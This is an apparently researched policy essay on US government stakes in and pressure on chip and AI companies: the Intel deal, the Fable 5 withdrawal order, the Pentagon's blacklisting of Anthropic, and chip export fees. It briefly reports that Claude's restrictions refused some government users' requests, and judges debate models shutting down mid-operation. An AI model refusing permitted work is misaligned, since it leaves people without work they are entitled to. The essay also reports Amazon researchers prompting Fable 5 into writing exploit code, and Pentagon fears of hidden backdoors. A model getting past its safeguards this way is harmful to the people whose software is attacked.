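During the Cold War the American government bought weapons from private companies but rarely owned shares in them. In August 2025 it became the largest shareholder in Intel, the only American company that both develops and makes leading-edge processors. In June 2026 the government forced one of the world's most capable AI models off the market for more than two weeks. Japan, South Korea and the European Union also spend public money on chips and computing, though mostly through published programmes. The American government relies more on individual deals and pressure, which brings it closer to Chinese practice, but American companies can still go to court and sometimes refuse.

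### How a government steers a company

Subsidies leave companies the most freedom. The government pays part of the cost of something it wants built, and a company that dislikes the conditions can turn the money down. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories in the United States, and companies that took the money had to limit their expansion in China for ten years.

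The US government can also influence AI developers by buying from them. In July 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, the same limit as Anthropic's. That month Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. A developer might respond by changing its model for everyone, since a separate government version costs money.

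The chip controls are based on export licensing, which lets officials refuse a sale, delay it or demand payment for allowing it, as Trump did with Nvidia's H200 chips.

Equity ownership gives the state part of the profits and usually a vote. A golden share has little or no financial value but lets its holder veto particular decisions. The US government took a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of the steelmaker's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). The president can use it to stop the company from moving its headquarters or closing plants.

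A direct order requires a company to do or stop doing something, with penalties if it disobeys. Officials need a legal basis to issue one, but they can also use the threat of an order to get a company to agree to a request.

### The Intel stake

Trump recalled telling Intel, "I think you should pay us 10% of your company" (Fortune, 2025), and Intel agreed. Two weeks earlier, he had been describing its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as conflicted and unfit for the job (Price and Liedtke, 2025).

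Intel's published terms gave the government 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The price of $20.47 a share was below the market price. Congress did not have to approve any new spending. Of the money, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and the other $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon.

On paper, the government has little control over Intel. It has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% of the shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its chipmaking business falls below 51%. This purchase would dilute the other shareholders, so the prospect of it discourages Intel from selling the factories. In return, the government gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share the profits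 from it.

Many other deals followed. The Council on Foreign Relations keeps a public list, and *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) counted 37 deals worth $27.6 billion by 30 July 2026, with about a third of the money in Intel. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) put the total at 40 companies in November, and CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* put it at 41 on 1 December. Most of these companies do not make AI. The government put $400 million into MP Materials, which mines rare earths, to reduce China's control over the supply of magnets. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies about $2 billion for quantum computing in return for shares.

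### Proposed stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

The US government does not own part of any leading American AI developer, but politicians and executives have proposed ways for it to acquire a stake. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and in companies using AI, and could pay the returns to American households. In early June Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Trump confirmed days later that his officials were also considering stakes, and said of Sanders's economics that "we have certain things that aren't that far apart". In the version under discussion, OpenAI would donate its shares. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists xAI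 among the other companies Trump had in mind and describes growing hostility to AI among his supporters.

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a donated 5% stake would be worth about $48 billion. That is roughly $370 for each of some 130 million American households, which would receive only the income from it. A compulsory 50% stake would be worth ten times as much and would probably let the government choose the board.

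In July OpenAI reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other AI companies do the same. He said he wanted Americans to share in the gains from AI. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby raised other possible motives, including winning Trump's friendship and government contracts. A stake would also give the government a financial reason to approve OpenAI's models quickly and hold up a competitor's.

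Anthropic and the administration denied that they had discussed a government stake in the company. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the AI developers. Asked why he did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By early December, senior White House officials were saying that people should take Trump's talk of a stake in Nvidia seriously (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*).

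### The order to withdraw Fable 5

The Commerce Department's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the government can control an AI model without owning a stake in its developer. Anthropic released the two on 9 June 2026 as versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found that they could prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

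David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the department's letter, which required a licence for every foreign user, including its own foreign employees. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

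The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public comment. Export rules normally apply to every company that sells a listed product. Just Security notes that officials had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

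The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A person who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law was enough. The department could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy of the model.

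Anthropic also disputed the facts, saying that every model it tested, including a Chinese one, could produce the same demonstration of the flaw as Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, attackers could still get elsewhere most of what the order denied them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law and a transparent procedure for doing so.

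On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained an extra filter, which it said stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised officials expanded early access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing capacity for government research. Some of this cooperation began before the order, but Anthropic also had good reason to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that the risk of the government turning its models off again could hinder the sale.

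### Japan, South Korea and the European Union

Japan directs part of its chip industry more heavily than the United States directs Intel. Eight companies, including Toyota and Sony, set up Rapidus in 2022 to make advanced chips in Hokkaido, but they initially invested only 7.3 billion yen. By 2025 the government had promised about 1.7 trillion yen, or more than $11 billion, so Rapidus depends on the state in a way Intel does not. Lawmakers debated and approved the state's large role beforehand, and in April 2025 parliament passed a law allowing the government to buy shares in companies of this kind. Officials also planned to take a golden share in Rapidus.

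European and Korean programmes concentrate on computing capacity. By October 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", centres built around public supercomputers where researchers and start-ups can get computing time free or cheaply. The European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund to help build up to five much larger sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. South Korea's government buys chips and lends them to companies and universities. It also runs a competition to build Korean language models, which companies chose to enter. In August 2025 it selected five teams and said it would drop the weakest in successive rounds.

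Korean companies have also shown that they can refuse the government's terms. In 2025 the government invited bids for a national AI computing centre in which public bodies would own 51%. No company bid in either of two rounds, partly because companies did not want the state in control. The government then cut the public share to below 30%, and a group led by Samsung's IT services company applied.

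These governments want to depend less on American suppliers as well as Chinese ones. The Fable order, which made no exception for allies, gave them another reason. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but three days after the launch British users lost access along with everyone else.

### Who appoints managers, and can a company refuse or sue?

In China, the Communist Party chooses the heads of the largest state-owned companies, while private AI companies choose their own under its supervision. American boards appoint their own chief executives, but in November 2026 Trump helped decide who would run Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The board rejected his offer to return, then reinstated him days later, after Trump publicly called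 for it. Trump said, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

The board may not simply have obeyed the government, since officials had removed an important reason for keeping Huang out. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, reports Trump's statement that the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and no security risk in his return. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* also describes official assurances to the company. The government had no shares in Nvidia and no legal right to influence the choice, so its influence probably owed more to Nvidia's need for export licences and official goodwill.

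Companies that refuse the American government can suffer for it. A shareholder lawsuit has revealed papers prepared for Intel's board before it agreed to the 2025 deal. According to the papers, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief was also told that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration. The papers give Intel's side of the conversation, and the full meeting notes remain sealed at Intel's request. But this account fits what happened to Anthropic, which refused a request about Fable 5 and then received an order. Anthropic had earlier refused the Pentagon, which responded by designating it a supply-chain risk.

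Chinese companies are less able to refuse their government. In 2020 regulators halted the record-breaking share sale of the payments company Ant Group less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. American companies are not always safe from such treatment, but Anthropic kept its management and its business, and continued to criticise the order while complying with it.

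The United States and China differ most clearly in the right to sue. Chinese companies may sue government agencies, but the courts answer to the party, so a company has little hope of overturning a decision that party leaders care about. In the United States, a shareholder's lawsuit exposed the pressure on Intel, and the legal technology company Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable order 11 days after it took effect. Anthropic is fighting the Pentagon's designation in court.

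American courts have limits too. The law behind the Fable order exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from the usual judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Courts are also slow. The government lifted the Fable order a week after Legion sued, and the Intel papers became public more than a year after the deal.

| | United States | Allied programmes | China |
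|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints managers? | Company boards, though Trump pressed Nvidia's to reinstate Huang | Company boards | The party at major state-owned companies, boards under party supervision elsewhere |
| Can a company refuse? | Yes, but officials may retaliate | Yes, as Korean companies did | Seldom, if the party considers the matter important |
| Can it sue? | Yes, though slowly and with limits on export cases | Yes | In law, but with little chance against the party's wishes |

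### The case for the stakes, and the case against

Supporters of the stakes first cite security of supply. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a Chinese blockade or invasion could cut them off. Private investors have little reason to pay for spare American factories that would be most valuable in a war, so the government may have to. This is a good argument for helping Intel, but not necessarily for owning part of it, because Congress had already provided the money as grants. The government's stake may still have helped by reassuring customers and investors that Washington would not let the company fail.

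The second argument is that taxpayers who share a company's risks should share its profits. In Intel's case, the government's shares were worth about $42 billion by July 2026, nearly five times what it had paid, while a grant would have earned far less. The gain is unrealized, however, and part of it may depend on the government keeping its shares. Mark Malek, whose investment firm owns Intel shares, told Fortune (2026) that the government's investment had turned the stock around, and asked, "If you pull that away, the question is then what happens?"

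Klaassen describes the government's stakes as bids for control "without an exit strategy". After the 2008 financial crisis, the government bought large parts of General Motors and the insurer AIG. It did so under a rescue law that provided for an inspector general and a congressional oversight panel, and it sold the shares within about five years. The current stakes have no comparable oversight and no set date for sale. Roytburg found no consolidated public record of them. She also found that, of the four agencies involved, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own shares, and Congress gave it that authority for development projects abroad.

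Critics also expect political favouritism. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that markets need general rules, "not personalized bargains". The concern is harder to dismiss because accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after his administration's investment had raised the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says that his children manage his assets in a trust. But when a president can help a company whose shares he owns, the public cannot easily tell whether he is acting for the country or for himself.

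### State capitalism, mobilisation or industrial policy?

The European and Korean computing programmes are ordinary industrial policy. Governments decide what they want to encourage, publish the terms and let companies apply. Japan's support for Rapidus is an extreme case of this. The CHIPS Act began that way too, but the Trump administration converted Intel's grants into a government shareholding, in a private deal that it did not offer to every recipient.

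The US government directs the AI industry less than it directed manufacturing during the Second World War. During the war, it stopped the production of civilian cars, told manufacturers what to build, and owned many of the factories. It acted under laws passed by Congress and sold most of the plants afterwards. Today, no official tells Nvidia how many chips to make, and private investors provide most of the money for AI.

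State capitalism is the closest description of the American approach. The Fulcrum's *Trump’s State Capitalism Marks a Radical Break in U.S. Policy* applies the term to the whole portfolio. The companies remain private, and the government steers some of them through shares, licences and pressure, as the Chinese state does. But the Chinese Communist Party has the organisation to pursue a plan across many companies for decades, whereas four separate agencies hold the American stakes and much of the pressure depends on what one president wants.

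Competition with China helps to explain why the US government chose to invest in chips and rare earths, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the Intel deal partly as a way to reinforce American dominance in AI. But it does not explain how the government made these investments. Japan fears dependence on China at least as much, yet its government asked parliament for the power to buy shares before using it. The threats to Intel's board and the lack of a public ledger therefore have more to do with American politics than with AI rivalry. The stakes may outlast the president who acquired them, and progressives are already considering how to use them for their own goals after the 2028 election (Mueller 2026, *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*).

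## What does the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show?

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years to bring AI into its work. In March 2026 it declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government was punishing the company for its views.

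### From contract to ultimatum

The two limits were not new. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Military users had looser terms than commercial customers and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The two remaining limits were written policy that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see what the military did with Claude.

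In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI.

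At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since Claude can't be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

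Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the Pentagon's request. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

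The paperwork came afterwards, with Hegseth signing the formal designation on 3 March on the basis of a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." To justify its actions, the government later gave the court a file that includes Amodei's January essay, which warned democracies against becoming like their autocratic adversaries.

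### What the label does

Hegseth used two laws. The older one, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that a global electronics industry had left military networks open to attack. It covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise undermine it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions listed "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements" as the likely culprits. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Before using section 3252, the secretary must state in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress.

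The other law is section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It applies to purchasing across the federal government, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Companies challenge a designation under it directly in the federal appeals court in Washington.

Section 3252 lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military information systems. Hegseth's post went further and forbade contractors to deal with Anthropic in the rest of their business, which the section does not allow. Government lawyers later retreated from the post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that even under the section 3252 label they could use it as a general tool to write software for a military system.

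By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. While asking a court for help, the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the most it could have earned from the July contract.

### Two designations, two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures within three weeks and ruled against most of them on 27 August, calling them "illegal and baseless".

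A company that alleges retaliation for speech must show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that officials acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin replied that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and praised its work. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

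The timing is weaker evidence than Lin suggests, because Hegseth had set the deadline two days before that refusal. The language of the announcements is stronger evidence. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum said that the risk grew when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

The government's technical case had also largely collapsed. Michael had warned that Claude could contain hidden backdoors and that Anthropic could disable it during a war. By the summer, the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, and it did not dispute evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it. Officials were meanwhile discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly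 begun to use. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing before acting, although she rejected the company's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In April, the same judges had refused to suspend it while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

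Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) summarises the majority's reasons. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported regulation of AI, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

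Lin's findings address only part of that worry, because a model trained to refuse certain requests can refuse one in the middle of a battle even if its maker has no access to it. But any company's model might do that, and the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it. The one refusal that government lawyers repeatedly cited to Lin involved a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

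Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her opinion that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems closer to what Congress meant, because sabotage depends on concealment and Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

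| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Judges Katsas and Rao, with Henderson dissenting) |
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| What the court reviewed | That designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | That designation only |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
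| Effect | Agencies and contractors may deal with Anthropic | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its information systems |
| Next step | Government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders under different laws, and neither court can overrule the other. The courts' accounts of Hegseth's motive are much harder to reconcile, since he made both designations on the same day in the same dispute.

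Neither case is over. Lin refused to delay her order, and the government's appeal was still pending in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its other case. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

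### Who should decide what the military may do?

The Pentagon's supporters argue that a company which decides what lawful operations the military may carry out is taking a power that belongs to elected leaders and their appointees. Their reason is that voters cannot remove Amodei as they could a president who misused AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology that "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael told the court that in December Anthropic's leaders had said to him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to either limit. If so, officers might have had to wait for a company's answer during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part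 in operations beyond its usage policy.

Anthropic replies that the government can buy from another supplier but may not punish one for disagreeing. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. In its appeal brief, quoted by MLex, the company said Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems". This argument does not depend on Anthropic being right about surveillance or weapons, and it would equally protect a conservative company from a future Democratic administration.

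The Pentagon's argument justifies ending the contract, but it does not explain why a company that makes aircraft parts should be forbidden to use Claude for its payroll.

"Lawful" use is also less clear than it sounds. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". In that case, Anthropic's first limit should have barely restricted the Pentagon. But government lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and intelligence agencies already buy Americans' location data without a warrant. Anthropic was therefore trying to impose by contract a protection that Congress had failed to enact. Citizens may welcome the protection, but it would depend on a company's goodwill.

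### What other companies accepted

Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard before the deadline. OpenAI signed its own contract on the evening that Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, as *AI 158 The Department of War* recounts. OpenAI's published terms let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately using them for domestic surveillance of Americans. These limits resemble Anthropic's, but the weapons limit depends partly on department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI had agreed to were "safety theater", though he was talking about a competitor that was taking over Anthropic's business.

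On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Jones Walker asks whether Anthropic was an outlier or an early warning of an industry-wide problem, and says the answer depends partly on whether the seven accepted materially weaker constraints. The public cannot easily check this because most of the terms are unpublished. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

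### Rivalry, retaliation and the Chinese comparison

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, offer an explanation for such conflicts. Governments want skilled private companies to build military technology but also want to control it, and more control tends to make the companies less useful. Rapid technical progress favours leaving companies alone, while rivalry between states favours coercing them. When both pressures are strong, Johansen and Kruck expect governments to impose strict rules backed by sanctions. That fits the Pentagon's demand and its threat to use the Defense Production Act, but it fits the blacklisting less well, because a government worried about China would be reluctant to give up one of its best models.

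In their posts, Trump and Hegseth complained about left-wing politics, arrogance and a company trying to dictate to the military. Neither post mentioned China. AI rivalry probably helps explain why the Pentagon wanted AI without restrictions, but domestic politics better explains how harshly it reacted when Anthropic refused.

Threatening to ruin a company for resisting an official demand is a common autocratic method, and American officials used it openly in this dispute. But Anthropic was able to publish its refusal, keep its management and sue ten days after the deadline. Its supporters before the D.C. Circuit included 149 former judges, retired military officers and Catholic theologians. A judge then ordered the government to stop most of its actions against the company.

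A Chinese company would have had far fewer options. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and its law on suing the government bars suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. Companies can still delay, claim technical difficulties or bargain in private. In 2019 Alibaba and Tencent reportedly declined to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. Two years later, Alibaba's affiliate Ant, whose share sale regulators had stopped, was sharing such data with the central bank. Either company would be very unlikely to criticise the military's demands publicly and then defeat the defence ministry in court.

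The American advantage will shrink if the D.C. Circuit's decision survives, because officials could then apply a law against sabotage to a domestic supplier that openly refuses a contract term. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. Anthropic makes a similar point in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic had the money and the other customers to fight for nine months, but a smaller supplier might accept the Pentagon's terms, and no court would review the dispute.

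## What happens when heads of government bargain directly with a few AI executives?

On 27 September 2026, two days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban on Claude, Trump had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The next day Trump told interviewers that Amodei's views were "much different, I think, than what is portrayed in the media", as Stan reports. Amodei's standing with the president had improved even though Anthropic's legal position had just got worse.

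Much of American AI policy now depends on Trump's relationships with a handful of executives. Since 2025 he has settled questions about chip exports, foreign data centres and the leadership of Nvidia in talks with them. The executives have gained permissions worth billions of dollars, and Trump has gained revenue for the government, investment announcements and influence over their companies.

### Who controls the AI industry?

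Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable models available to the public, and Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train and run them. Few other companies can afford to compete. The International Energy Agency found that capital spending by five technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The agency expected that spending to rise by 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion.

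Special voting shares give a few founders control of some of these companies. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta but has about 60% of the votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have just over half the votes at its parent company. Elon Musk controls xAI through his rocket company, SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic have more unusual governance. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of its board. These structures can be weaker than they look. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, after employees revolted.

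Nvidia has no special shares, and Jensen Huang owns less than 4% of it. His power comes from his reputation. When the board reinstated him in November 2026, the share price opened 33% higher, adding roughly $1 trillion to the company's value, according to Huamani and Madhani.

### Personalism in dictatorships and democracies

Personalism is rule in which decisions depend more on one leader's will and relationships than on institutions. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz score it from 0 to 1 using eight yes-or-no questions. Four concern politics: whether the dictator created his own party, whether he picks its top committee, whether that committee merely approves his decisions, and whether people need his personal trust to hold high office. The other four concern force: whether he personally controls the security services,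 promotes officers for loyalty, purges officers without a fair trial, and keeps armed units outside the regular army.

Personalism differs from autocracy. A dictatorship can score low on it if a party committee or a group of generals makes decisions together, and it can also develop in a democracy. Frantz, Wright and Andrea Kendall-Taylor later studied elected leaders whose parties exist mainly to advance the leaders' careers. They found that democracies ruled by such parties were more likely to backslide, in part because politicians who owed their positions to the leader did not restrain him. Democratic law also leaves some matters to a leader's discretion. An American president can pardon anyone for a federal crime without asking Congress, and his officials can grant or refuse export licences with little court review.

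None of the eight questions is about companies. To apply them to dealings with AI executives, one would look for a leader who personally settles matters that an agency normally decides, on terms that other companies cannot get and that may change if the leader changes his mind.

### Paying for permission to sell chips to China

In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from shipping the H20, a weaker chip designed for Chinese customers. In July officials said they would allow sales again. Huang met Trump in early August, and Trump reportedly told him, "I want you to pay us as a country something", according to Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*. Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and its competitor AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. The Commerce Department then began issuing licences.

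The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the department to charge a fee in connection with a licence application. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that, according to an official, the licences did not mention the payment. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a senior Democrat in the House, asked what legal authority the administration had, and complained that it was making American security principles "negotiable for the right fee". Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a rule requiring the payment. The arrangement raised little money because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

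On 8 December 2025, five days after another meeting with Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 and that the government's share would be 25%. This time officials put the arrangement into formal rules, which took effect on 15 January 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and H200s bound for China must now pass through the United States for independent testing. The government collects a 25% import duty when they arrive. Chips for use in the United States are largely exempt.

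*Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026), by a lawyer at an advocacy group, argues that this is still an illegal fee, which the government now collects at customs instead of through licensing. It adds that only Congress may create a tax and that the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. The government can reply that it is taxing an import, under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports for national security. But that reply is hard to believe, because Trump justified the duty by citing American dependence on foreign chips and then exempted nearly all the foreign chips that Americans buy.

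Dong thinks courts could review the payment despite the limits on their review of export cases, because Congress's ban on fees is clear. She lists many possible plaintiffs, including cloud companies that could lose Chinese customers and American AI developers whose Chinese competitors would get better chips. Most of them need the federal government's goodwill, which may discourage them from suing.

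For months the H200 deal produced almost no sales. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in one quarter. If the duty applied to the full price, the government would have collected about $600 million. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that by mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

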